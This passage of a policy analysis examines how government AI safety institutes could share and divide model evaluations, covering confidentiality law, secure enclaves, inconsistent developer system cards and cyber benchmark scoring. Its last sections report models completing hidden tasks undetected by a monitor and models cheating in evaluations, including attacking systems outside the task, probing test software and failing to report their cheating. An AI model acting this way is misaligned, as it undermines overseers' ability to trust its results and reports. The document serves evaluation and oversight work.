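The divided review also misses more flaws, meaning mistakes in the evidence that would change the assessment, such as a broken test or an unsuitable comparison. Each full review catches 70% of flaws, and the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 flaws, 30 remain after the first full review, 9 after the second and 2.7 after the third. In the divided version, 30 also remain after the lead's review. The two second readers then each catch 30% of the flaws still left, which reduces the number to 21 and then to 14.7.

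Dividing the work therefore saves 160 days but misses 14.7% of flaws instead of 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how the authorities use the time. The days saved would be enough for a lead and two second readers in three more risk areas, such as fraud by mobile phone, that nobody would otherwise have examined.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The figure of 2.7% is correct only if a flaw that the first reviewer misses is no harder than any other for the next one to find. That is unlikely if all three use the same tests and software. Suppose their shared method cannot detect 20 of the 100 flaws. Each full review still catches 70 flaws, all among the other 80. Together, three full reviews then miss the 20 undetectable flaws and almost none of the others, for a total of 20.2%.

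In the divided version, the lead misses 20 invisible flaws and 10 visible ones. If the second readers use the same method and each catches 30% of the remaining visible flaws, 4.9 visible flaws remain, and 24.9% of all flaws are missed. Three full reviews take 160 more days but now reduce the share of missed flaws by less than five percentage points, compared with 12 when mistakes were unrelated.

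The result changes if the second readers use different methods. Suppose each catches 30% of all the remaining flaws, including those the lead's method cannot reveal. The divided review then again misses 14.7% of the flaws. It takes 200 days of work and finds more flaws than three full reviews that all use the same method, which take 360 days.

But authorities need common methods to compare their scores, and a second reader can work faster with a familiar format. One solution is to use the same settings for the main tests and ask each second reader to try something different on a smaller set of tasks. The Network's cyberattack exercise of July 2025 followed a similar plan.

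### Which parts deserve a second full review?

The last column of the table shows how many extra days it takes to catch one more flaw, based on the invented figures. It divides the extra days in each row by the reduction in the chance of missing the flaw. This assumes that each risk area contains one flaw on average and that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement for one risk area | Reviewer-days | Flaws missed | Days for each extra flaw caught |
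|---|---|---|---|
| Lead only | 30 | 30% | – |
| Lead and one second reader | 37.5 | 21% | 83 |
| Lead and two second readers | 45 | 14.7% | 119 |
| Two full reviews and one second reader | 67.5 | 6.3% | 268 |
| Three full reviews | 90 | 2.7% | 625 |

On these figures, the authorities should give every area two second readers before they pay for a second full review of any area. A second full review is worth the money where a flaw would do unusual damage or where the second team would work differently.

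Elicitation is the strongest candidate for review by a second team. If four risk areas share the same elicitation set-up, one mistake can spoil the results for all four, so catching it is worth about four times as much as catching a mistake that affects only one. The second team should try to get more out of the model with its own prompts and tools, since repeating the first team's settings would probably repeat any mistake in them.

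Reassuring results about severe risks are the next priority for repetition by a second authority. The developer has a strong reason to find the error if Authority A wrongly reports that Heron is dangerous, but no reason to object if Authority B wrongly reports that Heron gives no help with biological weapons. The other governments may then do nothing. A trial with human volunteers may be too slow and expensive to repeat, so a second authority should review its design before it starts.

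Interpretation is also worth duplicating, especially when the method is new. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a brief on cooperation between AISI and the AI Office, suggests that the two bodies interpret the same results separately when they are unsure of the method. This takes little work compared with running the tests again, and a disagreement shows them where the evidence is weak.

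Routine scoring needs much less duplication. When a model passes a hacking challenge by finding a secret code, two authorities will rarely disagree about whether it succeeded, so a partner can check a sample of the records.

### Checking whether a partner is competent

The OECD workshop listed "lack of trust and confidence in the abilities of others" first among the barriers to shared pesticide reviews. By then, the member countries had run a pilot project to compare their reviews and had exchanged more than 700 review reports between 1995 and 1999. AI authorities could also test each other before relying on each other, and could practise on models that are already public.

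In a sample rerun, one authority repeats some of another's tests. The authority doing the rerun should choose the tasks at random, so that the other cannot prepare only the good ones. If 10% of a large set of tasks are faulty, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty task. If 5% are faulty, the chance falls to 64%.

The two authorities also need to agree in advance how large a difference between their results matters. Even if Heron's true success rate on the simulated attack is 30%, as Authority A reported, a rerun of ten attempts will produce at most one success about 15% of the time. A poor match on one task is therefore weak evidence against a partner, and a comparison over many tasks is more informative.

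A rerun with the partner's own software mainly checks whether the partner kept accurate records and reported them honestly. To check how well the partner elicits the model's capabilities, the second authority has to use its own set-up. If Heron then does much better, the partner had not brought out everything the model could do.

In a blind comparison, two authorities assess the same evidence without seeing each other's conclusions. Suppose A finds 20 flaws, B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. A caught 10 of B's 15 flaws, which suggests it catches about 67% of flaws, while B caught 10 of A's 20, or 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the total number of flaws is about 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so both missed roughly five.

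This method gives overly optimistic results when the authorities share blind spots, because both lists will omit the same flaws. A third authority could correct for this by inserting known flaws into the records and counting how many each reviewer finds. Since a blind comparison takes as much work as a second full review, authorities could run one every year or two in each risk area. They should keep each area's results separate, because a team that is excellent on cyberattacks may be weak on biology.

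Qualification rules take less work to apply. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators and presented it to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, says evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

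The rules concern the external evaluators that developers involve in their safety work. The European Commission said that its workshop would not cover requirements for the AI Act's scientific panel or for experts the Commission may appoint. A foreign institute could still use the criteria to describe its staff and experience. Governments would probably want to add a criterion on independence from political pressure, since an institute that takes no money from a developer may still answer to a minister who wants that company to succeed.

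Qualifications show only that an evaluator ought to be able to do the work, so an authority that plans to leave a whole risk area to a partner should also ask for a rerun or blind comparison in that area.

### Proposals for dividing work among the institutes

Several writers have proposed dividing work among AI safety institutes. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, suggests that countries could specialise by region or theme. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that agreed roles would reduce duplicated research and save time and money. It also warns that cooperation takes staff time and that the same small group of government experts already serves many international forums.

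Thurnherr and colleagues offer more detail. They distinguish four degrees of cooperation and apply them to the stages of an evaluation:

| Stage | Work together | Adapt to each other | Share information | Stay separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop tests | Tests for released models | Consistent ways to accredit test developers | Tools for developing methods | Tests that need very sensitive information or access |
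| Run tests | Joint tests of released models | Clear rules on who evaluates which systems | Testing tools | Tests that use sensitive information or access |
| Interpret results | Recognise each other's results | Regular meetings | Each body's interpretation | Separate interpretations where methods are uncertain |

They suggest that AISI might lead research on new methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office focuses on standard methods, their use in regulation and support for outside evaluators. AISI's experience with chemical and biological risks could also help the AI Office. They point out that specialisation is unfair if one partner's results are useful only in its own country. Specialisation would also have been one-sided in March 2025, because AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation.

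The proposal keeps joint testing mainly to models already on the market and recommends separate work where national security is involved, because each additional recipient of information could leak it. The most sensitive tests also need the rarest specialists, so the two bodies would save least on the work for which they are most short of specialists.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, propose tiers of membership instead. Core members, with established institutes and strong cybersecurity, would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, would join working groups and see selected material but not vote. Observers, including companies and universities, would join particular projects.

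The three writers recognise that formal tiers could offend countries that expected a higher one. Tiers could also become permanent, because a country that never leads an evaluation has little chance to learn how. A single tier for each country also fits poorly with a division by subject. Kenya might lead tests of fraud in Kiswahili better than Britain, even if Kenya has no simulated network for cyberattack tests. Authorities could avoid some of these problems by setting each country's level of participation separately for each risk area, based on reruns and blind comparisons.

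Belfield would go further and create an international AI agency, which could grow out of the Network and would harmonise and monitor national rules. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

Any of these plans could also make it harder to get access to models. Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results more widely. They also warn that governments may want to withhold findings about national security from some or all of their partners.

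## What may one authority show another?

A second reader can check an assessment only if the lead reviewer may share the evidence, and much of the evidence about a frontier model is secret. CyberScoop reports that while AISI was testing safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the British government unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems, test models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. OpenAI showed these to Britain, but that does not mean Canada or Singapore may see them.

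### Four kinds of sensitive material

Trade secrets include a model's weights, its training methods and the design of its safeguards. They belong to the developer, so the developer can consent to sharing them. A leak would help competitors, and stolen weights would let someone run the model without its protections. A leak could also end the cooperation from developers that most authorities depend on.

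Some findings are dangerous whoever owns them, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards of Heron, the imaginary model in the earlier examples. The authority that makes such a finding usually decides who else sees it, within the terms it has agreed with the developer. If the prompt leaks before the developer has fixed the problem, anyone can use it. The developer can still fix a model it hosts, but not copies of a model whose weights are public. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns that even test results can point attackers towards methods they would not have thought promising.

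Only the government that classified a piece of information can release it, whatever the developer wants. An authority might use secret intelligence about attacks on power companies to design a realistic test. A leak could then expose the source of the intelligence or a weakness in the power grid.

Test questions may be harmless to read but lose their value once a developer has them, because they can end up in a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. A model trained on the questions may look more capable than it is. It may also look safer than it is, if it has learned to refuse the prompts in a safeguard test but not similar ones. Whoever wrote the test can consent to sharing it.

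One transcript can contain all four kinds of material. Suppose Authority A based its simulated network on a real power company. The transcript of Heron's successful attack might reveal how the developer's safeguards work, a usable method of attack, classified facts about the company and the text of a private test. Before sending the transcript to Authority B, A would need permission from the developer, its own security service and possibly the author of the test, so it may be quicker to remove some passages.

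### Legal routes for sharing

The simplest way to share trade secrets is with the developer's consent. Project Orbis uses a signed letter for each application and each foreign medicines agency. An AI developer could sign a similar letter naming the model version, the authorities, the types of evidence and the permitted uses. The permitted uses would be the hardest part to negotiate. A developer might be willing to show AISI a weakness but object if the AI Office could use the same record to support a fine.

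Authorities also sign agreements with each other. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a memorandum under which Australia and Britain aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, exchange good testing practice and do joint research. The published aims do not include exchanging results for particular models or giving each other access to those models. Memoranda like this usually record intentions and cannot override a secrecy law or a contract with a developer.

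Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, lists what they must protect, including trade secrets, national security interests and classified information. Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether they would qualify.

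Sending evidence to the European Commission carries a different risk, because under its procedural rules anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for a case agrees that the developer's side may get access to it. The Commission may disclose even another authority's papers to prove an infringement, so AISI could not be certain that its private test questions would stay hidden from the developer's outside experts.

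EU competition law already uses a compromise called a "confidentiality ring", which restricts sensitive documents to a limited group of people (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Authorities could do the same for Heron by naming, say, ten people who may read the transcripts, instead of opening them to everyone at each institute.

Freedom-of-information laws can require a public body to release documents, including a partner's report, unless an exemption applies. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts confidential information from another state and material whose release would harm commercial interests, but officials must still weigh the public interest in releasing it. The American law exempts properly classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An authority can promise to consult its partner before it releases anything, but a court may still order the release.

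Export controls can block access to a model even when the developer and both authorities want to share it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. On that reading, Anthropic would need a licence to let a British tester log in to either model from an American government office, even though no file would leave the country.

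The department had not previously treated remote access this way. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of Anthropic's customers challenged the letter in court. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but lifting them did not settle whether it had the power to impose them.

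The letter covered the models and access to them, so a written test report could presumably still have gone abroad. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked to receive relevant US government information before Washington takes similar action again.

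Governments can share classified material through intelligence channels, such as the Five Eyes channels that Britain and Canada plan to use. These channels already have secure systems and vetted staff, but the recipient may be unable to show the material to a developer, a court or even its own technical team. The sender could help by writing a classified document about the threat and an unclassified one about what the model did.

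### What should the British and American institutes share with the Network?

To decide what the two institutes should share with the whole International Network, Thurnherr asks whether the information could include a company's proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, she says the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should not share it with the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. They should decide less clear cases individually.

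| Information | Share with the Network? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from running an institute, research plans | Yes | Newer institutes can grow faster and avoid repeating research |
| Standards for evaluations | Yes | Others can design, run and interpret tests better |
| Standards for managing risk | Yes | Countries can agree on how likely a harm is and still set their own limits |
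| Testing software, such as AISI's Inspect | Yes | Others can contribute sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Yes | A common reporting system becomes easier to build |
| Preliminary safety and evaluation research | Case by case | It avoids duplication but could reveal ways to make models more capable |
| Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Case by case | They improve foresight but could give someone a reason to seek access to a model |
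| Detailed test methods, including elicitation | Case by case | More institutes could run the tests, but attackers could use the same methods |
| Results of pre-release tests, shared after release | Case by case | They build trust, but too much detail could upset the developer |
| Results of tests run after release | Case by case | The same |
| Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Not by default | They could reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model |
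| Results of pre-release tests, shared before release | Not by default | They could leak to commercial or foreign competitors |
| Access to unreleased models | Not by default | The same |
| Weights, private training data and algorithms | Not by default | The same |

Authorities that share a review before release need at least the results of pre-release tests, and usually access to the model. Thurnherr would withhold both from the Network by default. By her reasoning, a small group of allies with their own agreement could divide such a review, while the ten-member Network could work on standards and methods. The British and American tests of 2024 fit this pattern.

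The categories are broad, and Thurnherr recommends splitting them. Scores in mathematics and biological weapons design currently fall in the same row. Her two questions also don't cover test secrecy. A set of test questions could contain no trade secrets and help no attacker, yet become useless once a developer had seen it. Authorities would also need to ask whether a test would still work after being shared.

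Thurnherr expected her advice to need frequent revision because the two institutes might lose their advantage in access to information, as AISI did with one model, Mythos 5.1.

### What could rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of cooperation between governments that distrust each other, such as those of the US and China. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

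They compare these risks across four areas of work and conclude that verification methods and common protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification checks an existing claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, so it can be designed to reveal less than open-ended testing. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are easier to share because they mostly contain what all the parties already know.

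Some evaluation work is fairly safe to share, even between rivals. They could compare how often models produce false or biased content, study why test results are unreliable, or write test questions together. Sharing general testing software such as Inspect also reveals little. Cyberattack tests are riskier to share because they may draw on national secrets, and joint test runs may give a partner privileged access to models and computers.

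Elicitation methods are especially sensitive because a technique that brings out more of a model's ability in a test can also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and is now built into some reasoning models' standing instructions.

These conclusions are expert judgments, and the study does not weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area. The areas that are easiest to share may also be less useful. For example, two rivals could agree on a protocol for reporting tests without learning anything about each other's models.

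### A ladder of disclosure

An authority that only wants to issue a warning needs to see less than one that wants to take a model off the market. The table sets out five levels of disclosure, using Authority A's cyberattack tests of Heron as an example.

| What A discloses | What the recipient can verify | Is it enough for the recipient's own decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only: Heron can break into a small, badly defended network | Only that A reached this conclusion | Enough to start an inquiry or issue a cautious warning if A has a good record; not enough to restrict Heron |
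| Summary with methods: ten attempts, three complete attacks, the tools, the budget and the model version | Whether the test suits the conclusion and A tested the same version | Enough for advice or a temporary precaution |
| Full report: all tests, settings, failures and limitations | Whether the figures agree and the conclusion follows from them | Usually enough for an adviser; a regulator may need to see the records behind it |
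| Raw transcripts: everything Heron and its tools did | Whether A scored the attempts correctly and the test worked | Enough to defend an account of what happened, but not of what Heron could do with better elicitation |
| Access to Heron | Whether the result recurs, and whether other prompts or tools change it | The strongest basis for a decision, if the recipient has the staff and time to use it |

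Even access to Heron would not tell Authority C how many of its electricity companies have weak networks.

Transcripts can reveal faults that a full report would miss, such as the wrong file name in the Network's hacking challenge, but they are also the records most likely to contain private test questions and working attacks. Instead of sending them all, A could let B's reviewers read a sample at A's office and take away only notes. As in a sample rerun, B should choose the transcripts at random. If 20 of A's 400 transcripts contain a fault, a sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one, though B's reviewers would still have to recognise the fault.

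### Running a secret test on a secret model

An outside evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them. Alternatively, the developer could give the evaluator the model's weights, but it will rarely agree to this. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that can keep each side's material hidden from the other. Its hardware encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

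1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave.
2. The enclave produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that this matches the software it expected.
3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code that will run. Either may hide parts of its code if the software can confirm that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
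5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip, so both sides must trust the manufacturer and believe that it would not conspire with the cloud company. They must also trust the software, because a program with a hidden flaw could leak the questions from the enclave.

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software, tried an early version with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for AISI's private questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute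 and 11 seconds of that time. The researcher could see the model's whole design, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using secret questions. The evaluation organisation AVERI used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

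The protection in this pilot still depended heavily on Google. It owned the model, ran the cloud service and provided the service that signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. Some of its code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. AVERI knowingly accepted this set-up. Although the source code for the enclave's operating system is open, outsiders could not rebuild an exact copy to check it. All the published accounts come from participants, and Trask and colleagues describe how the pilot worked but do not give Gemini's scores.

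The model was also small enough to run on one specialised processor, whereas the largest models need many connected processors. According to the report on the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between processors could reveal secrets about a model. Tests of hacking agents would need more development too, because an agent works through many steps with outside tools instead of answering a list of prompts.

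Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations. In a divided review, an enclave could let Authority B run private questions on Heron without showing them to the developer or Authority A. B could then verify more than it could from A's transcripts, while the developer kept its weights secret.

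But an enclave cannot replace legal permission. The developer still has to agree or be under a legal duty to give access, and the US government could treat the test as an export. The method also makes a finding harder to challenge. If B wants to restrict Heron because of its answers to secret questions, the developer will ask to see the questions. B may have to reveal some to defend its decision, and would then need to replace those.

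### Does confidential sharing hide mistakes?

When authorities exchange evidence privately, outside researchers cannot check it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Two governments can then rely on the same mistake without anyone else being able to notice. Britain's summary of the July 2025 exercise confused two models, and readers could spot the error because the full report was also public. A partner given only the summary in confidence would have had nothing to compare it with.

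Authorities can answer part of this objection by publishing later, as the British and American institutes did within a month of each release in 2024. An authority can describe a jailbreak once the developer has fixed it and publish test questions once it retires the test, but classified information may have to stay secret for decades.

Readers of a later summary would still miss a fault in a test if it appears only in the transcripts. The authorities would also choose what to publish about their own work. They could limit this problem by agreeing on a publication date before they see any results, and by listing what they withhold and why. For the most serious risks, they could let an authority that took no part in the review read the complete record. If that authority disagreed with the review, it could publish its conclusion without the dangerous details.

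## What would the authorities review when there is no standard submission?

AI has no equivalent of the Common Technical Document, the standard format for medicine applications, that authorities could divide among themselves for review. Each AI developer chooses its own tests, scoring rules and layout. When two developers report on the same risk, even with the same test, a reader may not be able to tell which model is more dangerous.

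### What developers write now

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model, giving its test results and describing its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September. Both cover biology, cyberattack, AI research and the model's own behaviour, but under different headings. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long.

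Developers also revise these documents after release. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores from tests it had misconfigured, rewritten parts of the section on the model's behaviour, and added appendices on newer products. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed corrections after two days because some charts named the wrong model. A second reader therefore has to know which edition the lead reviewer used.

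A company's safety framework applies to all its models and defines levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate framework for complying with laws such as California's and the EU's. Each company defines its own levels, but developers could at least adopt a common outline, since METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a free template.

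A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a similar form, and the September system card records how Mythos 5.1 affects each numbered claim. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task undetected by a monitoring model in 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. An older model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker than before. A second reader who disagreed would know which claim to dispute and what evidence to request.

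### The Model Report under the EU Code of Practice

The Model Report is the closest thing to a standard submission. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to give one to the AI Office for each model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what it must contain:

| Part | What the developer must include | What the developer decides |
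|---|---|---|
| The model | Its design, training, abilities and versions; how it should behave, including its system prompt (standing instructions) | How much detail a "high-level description" needs |
| Reasons for going ahead | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin; what would make that reasoning fail; how outsiders influenced the decision | How much risk is acceptable |
| Evaluations | All relevant results; the tasks, scoring and elicitation; comparisons with people "where applicable"; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation | Which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and how to score them |
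| Safeguards and security | Every protection and how it meets its goal; the limitations of the safeguards | Which protections to use |
| Outside evidence | Available reports from external evaluators, and why the developer chose them or had none | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| Wider changes and plans | Anything about the model that changes risks more generally; plans for the next six months | Which changes are important enough to report |

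According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code also requires evaluations to be valid under test conditions, to apply outside those conditions and to be reproducible. Developers can meet these quality standards with very different tests.

Five samples are enough to show a reader what a test looks like, but too few to check it. If 5% of a test's transcripts contain a fault, a random sample of five has only about a 23% chance of including one. The AI Office may ask for more samples. The developer must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. It doesn't have to give the report to AISI or CAISI, so they have no right to see it.

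### Two reports on cyberattack

Both September cards include results from ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack. It earns up to 16 "flags" for the stages it completes, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Both cards also include ExploitGym, which has 869 flaws in a wider range of software and gives no credit for partial progress.

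| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the developer ran | Four public tests, two internal ones, and attacks on real products supervised by experts | Two public tests and two that Anthropic developed, one of them with Mozilla |
| ExploitBench: elicitation | Several levels of reasoning effort | The test authors' own agent software, with a limit of 300 turns; in half the runs, prompts to keep trying |
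| ExploitBench: attempts | Five for each flaw | Ten for each flaw, five of them with the extra prompts |
| ExploitBench: main score | 100%, combining the flags from all five attempts | An average of 11.80 flags per attempt, or 12.61 with the extra prompts |
| ExploitGym: limit | A maximum number of tokens (pieces of text), with no time limit | Two hours or six hours |
| Human baseline | None | None |
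| Highest threshold | "Critical": the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | "Tier 2": the model runs whole cyber operations by itself, develops new methods of attack and adapts to keep its access |
| Conclusion | Astra has reached Critical | Mythos 5.1 is in Tier 1 but getting closer to Tier 2 |

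The two highest thresholds are similar, but the companies reached different conclusions. Astra may be better at attacks, or OpenAI may have tested more thoroughly or judged more cautiously.

OpenAI based its conclusion partly on the expert-supervised attacks. The experts could stop Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, though the experts later discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. But the security company Irregular, which OpenAI asked to test Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in one set and none of the seven hardest. A lead reviewer would have to reconcile these results before agreeing that the model had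 reached Critical.

Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" in Mythos 5.1. In one test, Anthropic gave the model fully patched software with no clues about where the flaws were, and the model took control of the program in 17 of roughly 830 cases. An assessor might ask why those 17 do not count as novel. Neither company names a test score that would put a model over its cyber threshold.

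A second authority with only the two cards could not work out:

- **whether the models had the same starting material.** OpenAI lists a description of each ExploitBench flaw and the history of the source code among the materials. Anthropic mentions only the vulnerable software and the patch that fixes it, which may just be a shorter description;
- **how the safeguards affected the scores.** Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. OpenAI's description of ExploitBench does not mention them;
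- **how often the expert-supervised attacks failed.** OpenAI describes "several" evaluations and two successes;
- **how well the judging worked.** In ExploitGym, an AI judge decides whether an attack used the intended flaw. Anthropic had each model judge its own attacks.

OpenAI had good reason to withhold the names of the products that Astra broke into, because some may still be vulnerable. It could have given the number of failed attempts without putting those products at risk.

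### Why do scores from the same test differ?

The ExploitBench scores differ largely because the companies calculated them differently. Mythos 5.1 built a full attack in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%. If every flaw were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 98% of the time. Some flaws are harder than others, so the real figure would be lower, but OpenAI's scoring rule would still bring Mythos 5.1 much closer to Astra's 100%. The authorities could check this if both companies disclosed the result of every attempt.

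Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how refusals are scored. On a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra answered 38 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and refused or only partly answered the other 16. Its score is 63% if those 16 count as wrong and 86% if they are excluded, and OpenAI's threshold is 80%.

| Treatment of the 16 questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 63% |
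| Leave them out | 86% |
| Count them as successes, as OpenAI does to be cautious | 90% |

SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refusals out of its scores. OpenAI's card therefore contains biology scores calculated in more than one way.

Developers also change their scoring over time. OpenAI changed how it calculates ExploitBench scores after the previous model's card, and this raised scores slightly. It also replaced the public grader for another test because that grader often could not trace an attack to the right flaw.

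Tools, prompts and budgets also affect results. Prompting Mythos 5.1 to keep trying raised its average on ExploitBench by almost one flag. In the browser attack, Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, which is far more help than a standard test provides. OpenAI limits ExploitGym runs by tokens and Anthropic limits them by time, and a reader cannot convert between them without knowing how fast each model ran.

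A model's score can fall to almost zero when its safeguards are on. CyberScoop reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced nearly 80% of known flaws in real open-source software without safeguards, and 1% with them. The first figure helps reviewers judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, and the second what an ordinary user could do. A report that gave only one figure, without saying whether safeguards were on, would be badly misleading. There is also no common measure of how strong safeguards are. In a proposal for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic noted that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

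Some models' training data included answers to the evaluations. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from its training data. ExploitGym would have rejected that attack because it gives credit only for the intended flaw. OpenAI warned that knowledge from training may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench score, so it built a private version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The private version is a better test of skill, but another authority cannot run it without OpenAI's help.

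### What AISI found about cheating

A model can also get a high score by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task or against its rules. AISI uses the word without implying that the model intends to deceive anyone.

The researchers studied cyberattack tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. Each task had rules about what the model could attack, and nobody told the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and flagged attempts to cheat. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases it missed. They describe the results as lower bounds.

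Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The difference between the two Claude models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

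Evaluators cannot rely on the models to report what they did. When AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how much cheating would raise a score. An attempt may fail, or the model might have solved the task without cheating. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results. But according to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

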